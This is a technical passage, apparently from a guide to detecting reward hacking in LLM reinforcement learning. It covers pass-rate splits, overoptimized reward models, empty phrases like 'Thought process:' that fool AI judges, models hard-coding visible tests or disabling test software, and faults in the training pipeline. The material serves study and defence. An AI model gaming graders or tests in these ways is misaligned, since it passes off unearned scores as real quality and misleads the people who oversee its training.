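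where p₀ is the starting pass rate and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With β = 1, a task that starts at 50% is practically at 100% after four rounds, one that starts at 20% settles near 68%, and one that starts at 5% settles near 31%. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.5, all three go to 100%. A task that starts at exactly 0 stays there for any β. A run with a weak penalty should thus end with one cluster at 1 and another made up of tasks that the starting model could never solve.

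Mroueh tested the theory by training a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, which raised its success rate on the test questions from 21% to 37.5%. Of a few randomly chosen questions, some quickly reached a 100% success rate, others oscillated, and those that started at 0 hardly moved. The theory leaves out GRPO's clipping rule and assumes that the model can change its answers to each task independently. In practice, learning one task can help with another, so a task at 0 can still improve, as in the MATH run by Chen and colleagues.

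### Pass-rate distributions in real runs

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides the clearest measurement of this split. The researchers trained a 360-million-parameter model on GSM8K with 128 rollouts per question and plotted the distribution of pass rates every 10 epochs for 50 epochs. Under GRPO, and under a close variant that skips the division by the standard deviation, the middle of the distribution emptied as questions moved to pass rates of 0% or 100%. The verifier only compared a final number with the known answer, so a broad exploit is an unlikely explanation for the split.

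The same paper shows that the U shape depends on the algorithm. Its own method divides a rollout's advantage by the group's mean reward instead of the standard deviation, which gives hard questions more weight. When training started from the same model, this method kept pass rates spread over the whole range. On test questions, the GRPO-trained model had a pass@16 of 40.1% and a pass@1,024 of 48.8%, so 64 times as many attempts added only 8.7 points. With the new method, the figures were 60.3% and 83.4%. If a team changes its algorithm between runs, a new U shape is therefore not by itself a sign of reward hacking.

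Chen and colleagues sorted training problems by how many of eight rollouts passed. Over 20 epochs, the share of problems with seven or eight passes rose from 16.0% to 64.3%. These counts give only a rough estimate of a problem's true pass rate. Under their uniform prior, a problem with eight passes still has a 5% chance of a true pass rate below 0.72, so a cluster at 8/8 contains many problems that the model sometimes fails.

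How fast the lower cluster shrinks is less certain. Bay and Yearick simulated 6,000 independent tasks with starting pass rates taken from Big-Math. The hardest quarter reached an average pass rate of 0.99 within 150 steps, so the U shape was temporary. In the GSM8K run, which used a real language model, the cluster at 0 was still there after 50 epochs. Each simulated task had its own single parameter, whereas tasks in a real model share parameters.

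### Splits that still point to a flaw

A U shape alone is no evidence of hacking, but the tasks in the upper cluster, and when they arrived there, can be.

Hard tasks that improve at the same time as easy ones can be a sign of reward hacking. If each task's log-odds of passing grew by 0.24 per step, tasks that start at pass rates of 10%, 1% and 0.1% would reach 50% after about 9, 19 and 29 steps. Legitimate gains on independent tasks should therefore appear on the easiest tasks first. An exploit that works on every task, like the replaceable test function in the LeetCode experiments, can raise pass rates on easy and hard tasks within the same few steps.

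Gains on hard tasks are not suspicious in themselves, because easy tasks have little room to improve. In *Is it RL or Data?* (2026), the hardest tier of problems accounted for 56% to 85% of GRPO's gain over the starting model, while accuracy on the easiest tier started at 92.0% and never rose above 97%. But GRPO mostly made the model reliable on problems it already solved occasionally. Tasks that the starting model never solved are a better place to look for reward hacking, because ordinary training barely improved them in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. If 100 of 300 such tasks go from no passes in 64 attempts to 15 or 16 passes in 16, ordinary training is an unlikely cause, although the model may have learned a skill that those tasks share, as with the bouncing-ball programs.

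To check whether the two clusters follow the verifier, a team can label each task by how its verifier works, for example by the number of tests, whether the prompt shows them, or which answer checker it uses, and compare tasks that had similar pass rates before training. Suppose 400 tasks started with pass rates below 10%, and the prompt shows all the tests for half of them. If 150 of the 200 tasks with visible tests now have pass rates near 100%, but only 30 of the 200 with hidden tests do, difficulty does not explain the gap, and the team should read accepted rollouts from the 150.

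Two groups of tasks can start at the same pass rate and still differ. *Where Groups Split* (2026) divided mathematics prompts into thirds by pass rate, then halved each third using a score designed to predict which prompts would keep producing mixed groups. In the lowest third, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached an accuracy of 0.401 after training on the high-scoring half and 0.328 after training on the other half. A gap of several points between two kinds of task is therefore normal, but a gap of 60 points is far outside that range. Broken environments could also produce the pattern, by holding tasks at 0 instead of lifting them to 1.

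When a rollout can earn partial credit, scores don't have to form two clusters, although the reward formula may still create some. In the LeetCode environment, which gave separate rewards for compiling and for passing the tests, almost every score was 0, 0.5 or 3.5. A dip test would flag those clusters even in a run without reward hacking. The team should first list the values that the formula makes likely, then look for clusters at other values.

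Suppose the reward is the share of 20 tests that a program passes, and the prompt shows three of them. Early in training, partly correct programs pass anywhere from 2 to 18 tests. If half of the rollouts later pass exactly three, the model has probably started to hard-code the visible examples. Under a pass/fail reward, those programs would all score 0 and look like ordinary failures, so a team using pass/fail rewards should still log how many tests each rollout passes. A growing cluster of rollouts that pass all 20 is harder to interpret, because a correct program and one that disables the test software would both be in it. Continuous scores from a reward model or an AI judge have no particular values they are likely to take, so a separate cluster in those scores is more informative.

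## High-scoring outliers under learned reward models and AI judges

Continuous scores have no preset values to cluster around, so a separate group of high scores means that those rollouts share something the grader rates highly. The team needs to find out whether that shared feature deserves the score. Continuous scores also have no cutoff between accepted and rejected rollouts, so a hack is a rollout that scores far higher than its quality warrants.

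### Why reward models fail far from their training data

A reward model usually learns by comparing answers from a model that has not yet been through reinforcement learning. Training then changes the answers, so the reward model has to score text unlike the text it learned from. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that many reward models become less reliable when the subject, difficulty or format of the answers changes. Because reinforcement learning favours whatever scores highly, it tends to find the answers that the reward model overrates.

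*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the effect. Human ratings were too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller reward models on most of them. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and tracked the scores from both the small and large reward models. The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell.

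They described the stand-in's score as a function of d, the square root of the *KL divergence*, which measures how far a model's answers have drifted from those of the starting model. The gain was d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning and d(α − βd) for *best-of-n*, which samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. For best-of-n with α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the gain in true quality peaks at 0.8 when n is about 150 and falls to 0.6 by n = 22,000. These curves are averages, so they don't show whether a few outliers or a small error in every answer caused the fall.

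More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove for a simplified model that the gain in true quality is at most

σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread in quality between answers, and p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If p were 0.01, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the data limit on the gain by about 45%, and if p were 1, by about 24%. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter stand-in for human judgement, a law of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation. A reward that keeps rising after K has passed the logarithm is therefore suspicious even without a separate cluster, although p is hard to estimate in practice.

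### Heavy-tailed errors

Whether hacks form a distant cluster depends partly on how often the reward model makes very large errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the reward as true quality plus an error. The error is *light-tailed* if large values become rare at least exponentially fast, as in a normal distribution, and *heavy-tailed* if they become rare more slowly. With heavy tails, they prove, a model can earn any amount of reward while staying as close as it likes to the starting model and writing answers that are no better. The argument goes as follows:

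1. Pick a very large error t, which the starting model's answers reach only with a tiny probability.
2. Raise the probability of such answers to c/t, and leave the other answers alone.
3. Average reward rises by about c or more, because an extra t arrives c/t of the time.
4. As t grows, the KL divergence from the starting model shrinks towards zero.

Suppose a reward model's errors exceed t with probability 1/t². A policy can then raise its average reward by at least 2 by increasing the probability of answers with errors above 100 from 0.01% to 2%, at a KL divergence of 0.09. If it uses answers with errors above 1,000 instead, their probability rises from 0.0001% to 0.2%, and the divergence is only 0.013. If the errors were normal with a standard deviation of 1, a gain of 2 would need a divergence of 2. A penalty on KL divergence, the usual safeguard, would barely discourage the heavy-tailed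 hack. In a histogram of scores from the first case, 98% of the rollouts would look unchanged and 2% would sit far to the right.

The paper reaches a similar result for keeping only answers with a reward above some threshold. If errors are heavy-tailed and independent of quality, an extreme score almost always comes from an extreme error, so as the threshold rises, the selected answers become no better than average. If errors are sufficiently light-tailed, the selected answers keep getting better. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that errors and quality are probably not independent in practice.

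They also tested two reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 answers from a chat model were roughly normally distributed. A search for high-scoring text found a sequence that scored only 1.9 above the average answer. The chat model was so unlikely to write this sequence that using it 1% of the time would add 0.02 to average reward at a KL divergence of 13. These reward models therefore probably had light-tailed errors, but two models are too few to show that others do too. The problem in the theorem can't occur when the reward has a fixed maximum. With a judge that scores from 0 to 1, hacks score near 1, as do the best honest answers.

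GRPO limits how much a single outlier can affect the update, but the outlier also shrinks the differences between the other rollouts' advantages. If one rollout scores 100 and the other 15 average 2, the outlier gets about the same advantage as a lone pass in a pass/fail run, +3.87. A rollout that scores 1 gets −0.30 and one that scores 3 gets −0.22, so the update hardly distinguishes a poor ordinary answer from a good one.

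### Looking for outliers inside the reward model

A team can also look for outliers in the reward model's internal representation, the list of numbers it computes from an answer before producing a score. Wang and colleagues argue in their survey of reward hacking that tracking outputs is not enough, because a model can adopt a superficial trick such as a flattering tone with very little KL divergence.

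The best-documented method comes from Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. They train a reward model called InfoRM to discard information about an answer that doesn't help to predict which answer people prefer. The check then has four steps:

1. Compute InfoRM's representation of many answers from the model before reinforcement learning, and take their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ.
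2. For each new answer with representation s, compute the squared *Mahalanobis distance*, (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ), which counts a deviation as larger in directions where the original answers vary little.
3. Convert the distance into a p-value with a chi-squared distribution, assuming that the original answers follow a normal distribution.
4. Report the share of new answers with a p-value below 0.01.

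With two-dimensional representations, an answer at distance 2 has a p-value of 0.14, which is unremarkable, and one at distance 4 has a p-value of 0.0003. If nothing has changed, about 1% of answers should have p-values below 0.01, or about five in a batch of 512.

Miao and colleagues tested this on four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and on 15 datasets. Answers that GPT-4 had labelled as hacks, such as repetitive or needlessly cautious ones, were consistently much further from the original answers than normal answers were. Ordinary (Euclidean) distance and cosine distance did not separate hacks from normal answers. During training against a standard reward model, the share of outliers stayed low at first and then rose sharply.

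Outliers in a standard reward model's representation did not reliably correspond to hacks, so a team can't assume the test will work on the reward model it already has. The distance also measures how unusual an answer is, not how bad it is, so a new and better style of answer might raise the share of outliers too.

Later methods learn what hacks look like instead of relying on distance alone. *IR³* (2026) compares answers from before and after training to reconstruct the reward the model seems to have learned, then breaks that reward into interpretable features. These features identified hacked outputs with over 90% precision and an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.91. (AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random hack above a random normal answer.) *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trains one model to find exploits in a fixed reward model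 and an auditor to recognise them from its internal representations. The auditor then reduces the reward for suspicious answers, which makes it part of the grader, so a team should keep a separate check outside training.

### Phrases that win a judge's approval

AI judges have weak spots too, and some are very simple. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that they noticed the problem when a training run collapsed into answers shorter than 30 tokens, such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, approved these answers even though it was given the question and the correct answer each time. The researchers then tested a range of judges on ten such empty responses. The table shows how often several of those judges accepted two such responses on a set of questions from many subjects.

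| Judge | "Thought process:" | A single colon |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 73.0% | 77.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 67.0% | 49.2% |
| GPT-4o | 28.9% | 4.7% |
| o1 | 3.4% | 0.4% |
| Claude 4 | 0.5% | 1.0% |

Larger judges were often more vulnerable than mid-sized ones. Asking the judge to reason first, or taking a majority vote, did not reliably help, but removing the question from the judge's prompt helped substantially. Retraining worked best. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 examples of opening sentences, labelled as wrong, to 160,000 ordinary judgments. The retrained judges accepted almost none of the ten responses, even though the added examples did not include them. The smaller retrained judge still agreed closely with human graders.

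Judges like these return yes or no, so the hacked answers wouldn't stand out in a histogram of rewards, but they would cluster near zero in a histogram of answer lengths.

### Planting biases in a judge

Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to know when hacking began. To avoid this problem, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted one bias at a time in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. In their environment, CHERRL, one judge scores an answer against a rubric, and a second adds 0.5 if the answer contains a chosen feature: particular words, a fixed structure, a blessing, or praise of the answer itself. The model trains on the sum, while the researchers log the two parts separately.

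They trained Qwen3-4B using GRPO with each of the four biases on two sets of prompts, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical questions. Six of the eight runs ended in hacking. The exceptions were the blessings on VerInstruct and the fixed structure on HealthBench, perhaps because such answers were too rare at the start of training.

CHERRL defines onset from two signals, each smoothed over five steps:

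- The *reward gap* is the average difference between the total score and the first judge's score. Since the bonus is 0.5, a gap of 0.10 means that one answer in five received it.
- The *shortcut share* is the percentage of answers scoring at least 0.99 that contain the planted feature.

Onset is the first step at which both signals reach their thresholds. To avoid depending on one pair of thresholds, the researchers tried gaps of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12 with shares of 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%, and took the most common onset step among the 12 combinations. These thresholds are well below one half, so the onset of hacking comes earlier than it would under the definition in *SimHack*.

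| Prompts | Planted bias | Onset step | Odds ratio | Benchmark score | Score without the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 | 33.3 |
| VerInstruct | Structure | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 | 33.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 | 33.3 |
| HealthBench | Blessings | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 | 47.4 |
| HealthBench | Words | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 | 47.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 | 47.4 |

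The odds ratio compares how often good and poor answers contained the feature in the first 60 steps. A value below 1 means the feature was more common in poor answers. Within each set of prompts, the lower the ratio, the later the onset. This makes sense because a feature found mostly in good answers spreads along with them, while low scores slow the spread of one found mostly in poor answers.

The benchmark scores come from separate tests of the same skill. The untrained model scored 31.7 for instructions and 42.8 for medicine. Every hacked model did worse than the model trained without the bias, but two of the hacked medical models still beat the untrained model. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark that an AI judge also scores, some hacked models declined little, possibly because that judge rewarded the same features.

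After onset, the share of answers with the shortcut grew quickly in every run except the one with the fixed structure. Qwen3-4B produced that structure only 66% of the time when asked directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features. A hack that is hard to perform can therefore spread without a jump.

CHERRL also includes an AI agent that reads saved rollouts and scores to estimate when hacking began, without seeing the separate judges. Its best version was off by an average of 20 steps per run. Two simpler monitors, which read a few samples from each of 16 steps, missed three of the six cases. The test covered only runs with hacking, so it did not measure a false-alarm rate.

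### A weak judge, a strong judge and a panel

Judges in ordinary use also reward answers that don't deserve it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical prompts and, separately, on science prompts. Each prompt has its own rubric, and an AI judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion. Training used either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the same answers but had no influence on training.

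Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria, and the strong judge agreed on 92.1% of both. Every 25 steps, the researchers measured the *exploitation rate*. This is the share of criteria the training judge newly credited but all three panel members rejected, with each criterion weighted by its importance in the rubric.

| Training judge | Medical | Science |
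|---|---|---|
| Weak | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no trend | 19–28%, no trend |

With the weak judge, training reward rose sharply while the panel's score levelled off. The medical model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge, the score was still improving at the end. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong judge, but both made the same kinds in similar proportions, such as giving credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion or only implied a claim.

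This kind of hacking is unlikely to produce a separate cluster. In a sample of the rubrics, prompts averaged about 26 criteria, so if the criteria carry equal weight, one undeserved credit adds only about 0.04 to the score. Many small errors would shift the whole histogram to the right, just as real improvement does.

The panel is expensive to run, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tried a measure that needs only the model in training. They put the rubric into the model's prompt, had it write answers, and measured how much less probable those answers became when they removed the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns to satisfy rubrics without seeing them. It tracked the panel's reward, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. Under the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while training reward kept rising until the end of training or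 close to it. They trained each combination only once, so they can't say how much these results vary by chance.

A better judge also didn't fix the flaws in the rubrics. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, so adding material usually raised the score and padding lowered it little.

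### Checking a high-scoring cluster

Suppose 40 of 512 rollouts form a second cluster. A team can investigate it in five steps:

1. **Remove differences between prompts.** Reward models usually learn from pairs of answers to one prompt, so their scores for different prompts may not be comparable. Score the starting model's answers to each prompt and subtract their average from later scores.
2. **Plot the histogram at regular steps.** Use the same axes throughout, and note when the second cluster appears and how fast it grows.
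3. **Separate the top cluster.** Cut at the lowest point between the two humps. The dip test can confirm the split, but it needs enough scores: a group of 40 in 512 is clear when the test uses every score and borderline with the 200 that rlwatch uses.
4. **Sample from both clusters.** Draw perhaps 20 answers from the top cluster and pair each with a lower-scoring answer to the same prompt. Read several pairs to see what the top answers have in common.
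5. **Rescore the pairs with a different judge.** Use a model from another family, hide the original scores, and show each pair in both orders. Ask once with the rubric and once without it.

If the top answers are only as good as the others, they should win about 10 of the 20 comparisons. They would win five or fewer by chance only about 2% of the time, so a result that low means they are probably worse than the answers they outscored. If they win 18, the cluster is probably a real improvement, unless both judges share a bias. For code and mathematics, a strict grader is a better second opinion than another judge.

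The choice of second judge matters. *RH-Detect* (2026) tested how well off-the-shelf language models recognise reward hacking in examples from 11 public datasets, and their AUROC on open-ended answers ranged from 0.817 to 0.962. The four strongest models did worse on two sources of long transcripts of agents using tools, so a team training agents should have people read more of the top cluster.

### When honest training makes a high cluster

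A second cluster of scores can appear without reward hacking when a model learns one good habit. For example, if it starts answering the question in its first sentence and people like this, those answers will score higher than the rest until nearly all answers do the same. Different kinds of prompt can also create clusters, as when a reward model scores polite refusals of harmful requests higher or lower than ordinary answers.

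The score alone isn't enough to tell a good format from an exploit. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) gives an example of two summaries that a judge scored at 8.2 and 8.1 out of 10. People gave 5.1 to the first, a repetitive text full of bullet points and headers, and 7.9 to the second. The paper's test rewrites each answer once changing only the format and once changing only the content, then compares the effects on the judge's score. Changing the format lowered the repetitive summary's score about four times as much as the good one's.

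The test found 78.6% of the gamed answers in 1,200 human-labelled examples and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the honest ones. Of the answers it flagged, 74.2% were gamed. About 17% of the examples were gamed, far more than a team would expect early in a run. If only 2% of rollouts were hacks, and the detection and false-positive rates stayed the same, about four in five flagged answers would be honest.

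The same idea works on a whole cluster. A team can rewrite lower-scoring answers in the format of the top cluster without changing what they say, then score them again. If the scores jump but people see no improvement, the reward model is overrating the format. If people also prefer the rewritten answers, the format does improve them, though possibly by less than the scores rose.

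## Training faults that resemble cheating

Reward can jump, collapse or split because part of the training system is broken or has changed, without the model finding an exploit. The most studied fault is *training-inference mismatch*, in which the software computes slightly different probabilities when sampling rollouts than when updating the model. With this fault, reward typically rises for a while and then stalls or collapses. Small batches, a new mix of tasks, broken test environments and truncated answers produce other curve shapes.

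### Why sampling and training disagree

Most teams run the same model in two programs. An *inference engine* such as vLLM, built for speed, generates the rollouts. Separate training software then recomputes the probability of every token to calculate the update. The two programs compute slightly different probabilities, so, as Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) pointed out, the model learns from the samples of a slightly different model when it should be learning from its own.

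Much of the difference comes from rounding. Many teams use BF16, a 16-bit number format in which the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. If a program adds 0.003 to 1 twice, rounding each time, it gets 1. But if it adds the two small numbers first and then adds their sum to 1, it gets 1.006, which rounds to 1.0078. Two programs that add in different orders can therefore get different results from identical weights.

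The programs may also round at different points. Ke, Cai and Wang (2026), in *Where Rounding Happens Matters*, found that software keeps intermediate results in 32 bits when it merges several operations into one, but rounds each result to 16 bits when it runs them separately. The problem is worse in *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only a few of their sub-networks, or experts, for each token. A tiny numerical difference can change which experts run, and so change everything computed afterwards.

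The sampling program may also have outdated weights, because fast systems let it keep generating text while the trainer updates the model. Khatri and colleagues made the trainer wait whenever it got a set number of steps ahead, and found that a limit of eight steps worked best. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, call the error from outdated weights *policy lag*. It grows with every update, whereas the rounding error stayed roughly constant in their 40-step runs.

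### How the mismatch biases the update

Suppose the model has to choose between two equally good tokens, A and B. The training software gives each a probability of 0.50, but the sampler picks A 55% of the time. If rollouts through this point have an average advantage of a, the expected push on the log-odds of A is

a(q − p) = a(0.55 − 0.50) = 0.05a

where q is the sampler's probability for A and p is the trainer's. With matching probabilities, the pushes from A and B cancel. Here training favours A if the rollout is heading for a correct answer (a is positive) and B if it has already gone wrong (a is negative), although neither token is better. Li and colleagues use the term *drift* for this part of the update.

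GRPO's clipping rule doesn't prevent drift in the common set-up that Ke and colleagues used, because it compares the training software's new and old probabilities and doesn't use the sampler's.

Longer rollouts can make the training update less accurate. *Beyond Precision* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that the error in the update is at most proportional to the square of the rollout's length, so tripling the length multiplies the bound by nine. In the paper's runs on two Qwen3 models, the average length rose from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 around step 100. The smaller model's accuracy collapsed at about step 300, so the change in length gave about 200 steps of warning.

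### Reward that rises and then falls

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) introduced VeXact, an inference engine whose probabilities match the training software's exactly, to test whether mismatch alone can ruin a run. The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on mathematics with vLLM and again with VeXact. With vLLM, training reward rose to 0.574 and then, after step 280, fell to 0.255. Validation reward fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, training reward reached 0.753 and validation reward reached 0.534.

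A smaller model trained with GRPO had a more confusing curve. Under vLLM, reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and then collapsed to nearly zero after step 1,665. Under VeXact, it stayed near 0.93. Runs with two other random seeds led to the same conclusion. The KL divergence between the model before and after each update, which many teams log, stayed close to normal during the first 700 steps of the failing run.

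Ke and colleagues saw training collapse after changing only how the software executed a model. Training was stable when sampling and training both used merged operations, and when neither did. When only one of them did, accuracy rose and then fell. Switching the sampler to match the trainer restored stability, even though the two still produced slightly different results.

Mismatch can also stop progress without a collapse. Li and Liu (2025) distinguish bias, which pushes the model towards the wrong solution, from variance, which can stall training.

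### Objective-level hacking

In mixture-of-experts models, the mismatch between the trainer's and sampler's probabilities can grow during training. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured this in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model, in *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking*. For each sampled token they computed ρ, the trainer's probability divided by the sampler's, which would be 1 without any mismatch. The standard deviation of ρ across all tokens in a step rose 88%, from 0.0142 to 0.0266. In a seven-billion-parameter model that is not a mixture of experts, it rose only 2% over the same number of steps.

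Dong and colleagues explain the growth by what the algorithm is really maximising. Since the sampler chooses the tokens, a token with a low ρ turns up more often than the trainer's probabilities imply. The effective objective is the intended one plus an extra term, approximately

ΔJ ≈ Σ Cov(X, 1/ρ)

where X is a token's contribution to the intended objective. Training can increase this term by making tokens with a positive advantage more likely in the sampler than in the trainer. That widens the mismatch, which strengthens the unwanted term. They call this *objective-level hacking*.

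They tested the idea by deliberately distorting token weights in a version of the algorithm where the mismatch did not grow abnormally. Multiplying the weights of tokens with a probability below 0.1 by 3, 2 or even 1.2 made the mismatch grow, and larger factors made it grow faster. Setting those weights to zero had a similar effect. Multiplying every weight by random noise with an average of 1 did not make the mismatch grow, so a consistent bias matters more than noise. Stronger clipping of individual tokens, which many teams use to keep training stable, also sped up the growth.

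Objective-level hacking is only loosely analogous to reward hacking. Reward hacking exploits a flaw in the verifier, whereas objective-level hacking can occur with a perfect one. In objective-level hacking, the rollouts contain no exploit for a reader to find, and an audit could find that every accepted answer is correct. Reward hacking also usually raises reward, while objective-level hacking tends to degrade the model until reward falls.

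### Precision fixes and importance sampling

Higher numerical precision often helps, and sometimes it changes the reward a team should expect from a run. Khatri and colleagues' fitted ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 when they used 32-bit arithmetic in the model's final layer, in both the sampler and the trainer. That gain is more than four times their margin of 0.02 for differences between runs. A team that made this change and compared the new run with old ones would see a suspiciously high reward even though the model had not exploited anything.

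Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, made the mismatch over whole rollouts about 24 times smaller by switching both programs from BF16 to FP16. FP16 is an older 16-bit format that is eight times as precise but covers a narrower range of values. They tested the change on 1,460 mathematics problems that the starting model already solved in 20% to 80% of attempts, so a sound method should reach nearly 100%. With BF16, GRPO peaked at 73% in one software framework and 84% in another before collapsing, whereas training with FP16 reached about 99%. The same kind of problem set can show whether a run that stalls early has a fault, because the problems are neither trivial nor out of reach.

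Zhang and colleagues report that FP16 did not prevent collapse in their runs, but cutting the learning rate to a tenth did. At the lower rate, performance surged at around step 1,500, so an ordinary setting can produce a late jump too. Their result suggests that mismatch causes instability but also results partly from large, noisy updates.

Ke and colleagues prevented collapse in all four models they trained by making a much smaller change. They kept 32-bit intermediate results only in the part of the model that encodes word position, and only in the training software. In three models that they measured at fixed weights, this change reduced the mismatch by just 3% to 22%, so the average size of the mismatch is a poor guide to whether a run will fail.

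Another approach leaves the mismatch in place and corrects the update with *importance sampling*, which multiplies each token's contribution by the trainer's probability divided by the sampler's. In the example with tokens A and B, A gets a weight of 0.50/0.55 = 0.91 and B gets 0.50/0.45 = 1.11, and the drift disappears. But a token with a probability of 0.50 in the trainer and 0.01 in the sampler gets a weight of 50 and can dominate the update. Teams therefore cap the weights, which reintroduces some bias.

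*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single cap treats tokens unequally. If the two programs' odds for a token differ by a factor of three, the weight is 2.6 when the trainer's probability is 0.20 but only 1.02 when it is 0.99. A fixed cap of 2 would cut the first weight and leave the second unchanged. The paper's correction uses a tighter cap for tokens predicted with more confidence, and it had the best average score among the corrections compared on three mixture-of-experts models.

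Results for the simpler corrections conflict. Qi and colleagues found that capping weights token by token only delayed the collapse. They also found that discarding whole rollouts with extreme weights, a method from *When Speed Kills Stability* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), was stable but slow. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, only the token-by-token version prevented collapse.

Part of the explanation may be that rounding errors and outdated weights need different corrections. Li and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model on arithmetic puzzles, once with a sampler that used 8-bit numbers and once with one that kept its original weights for all 40 steps. They also tried *score centering*, which subtracts the drift directly. The model scored 8.2% before training and 46.5% after it with a normal sampler.

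| Correction | 8-bit sampler | Outdated sampler |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Importance sampling | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

### Small batches and changing tasks

The noise in mean reward depends far more on the number of tasks in a batch than on the number of rollouts. The table shows three ways to arrange 512 rollouts, assuming the same distribution of pass rates as the earlier noise estimate (mean 0.5, standard deviation 0.35 across tasks).

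| Tasks per step | Rollouts per task | Standard deviation of mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 4 | 0.03 |
| 32 | 16 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 128 | 0.18 |

With four tasks per step, the reward differs by 0.25 or more between neighbouring steps about a third of the time. These changes are both rises and drops. Averaging over 20 steps reduces the standard deviation to 0.04, which removes the spikes but not a jump caused by an exploit.

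A change in the task mix produces a lasting step in mean reward, and the model may be learning at the same time. Suppose easy tasks go from 30% to 50% of the batch, while the pass rate rises from 0.80 to 0.82 on easy tasks and from 0.20 to 0.24 on hard ones. Mean reward rises by 0.15, from 0.38 to 0.53. The higher pass rates account for about 0.03 of this, calculated by multiplying each task type's change in pass rate by its average share of the batch (0.4 × 0.02 + 0.6 × 0.04). The change in mix accounts for the other 0.12.

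A planned curriculum changes task difficulty during training, which causes steps in the reward curve at predictable times. Khatri and colleagues found that curriculum choices mainly change how quickly a model learns and hardly affect its final level on held-out tasks. A curriculum is therefore a good explanation for a step in training reward but a weak one for a much higher final level on held-out tasks.

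The mix can also change by accident. Li and colleagues warn that some systems hold long rollouts back for a later step, so a batch's makeup depends on how long the rollouts turned out to be. Suppose half of all rollouts are short and pass 70% of the time, and the other half are long and pass 30% of the time. The true average is 0.50. If the system holds back 60% of the long ones, the logged reward is 0.59, and it falls below 0.50 when the delayed rollouts arrive together in a later batch.

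### Broken graders and truncated answers

Coding tasks usually run the model's program in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that protects the rest of the system. If the sandbox crashes, the grading code may record a failure, or find no failed tests and record a pass. Suppose the honest pass rate is 0.30 and three of 16 grading machines break. Reward rises to 0.43 if those machines pass everything and falls to 0.24 if they fail everything.

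Reward changes as soon as the machines break, whereas an exploit usually needs time to spread. At the rate Prime Intellect's planted words spread, a strategy takes about 18 steps to go from 10% to 90% of rollouts. If the team logs reward at every step, a rise within a single step is therefore more likely to come from the grader or the tasks than from an exploit.

The effect of broken environments depends on how the system assigns work. If each rollout goes to a random machine, the fault raises or lowers pass rates on every task and adds random rewards to the update. If each task has its own environment, pass rates on the affected tasks go to 0 or 1, and the rates split into two clusters.

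When a fault makes programs pass whether or not they are correct, the wrong ones already count as hacks, even though the model has done nothing new to earn the reward. If some programs trigger the fault more often, for example by using too much memory, training will make such programs more common, and the fault becomes an exploit.

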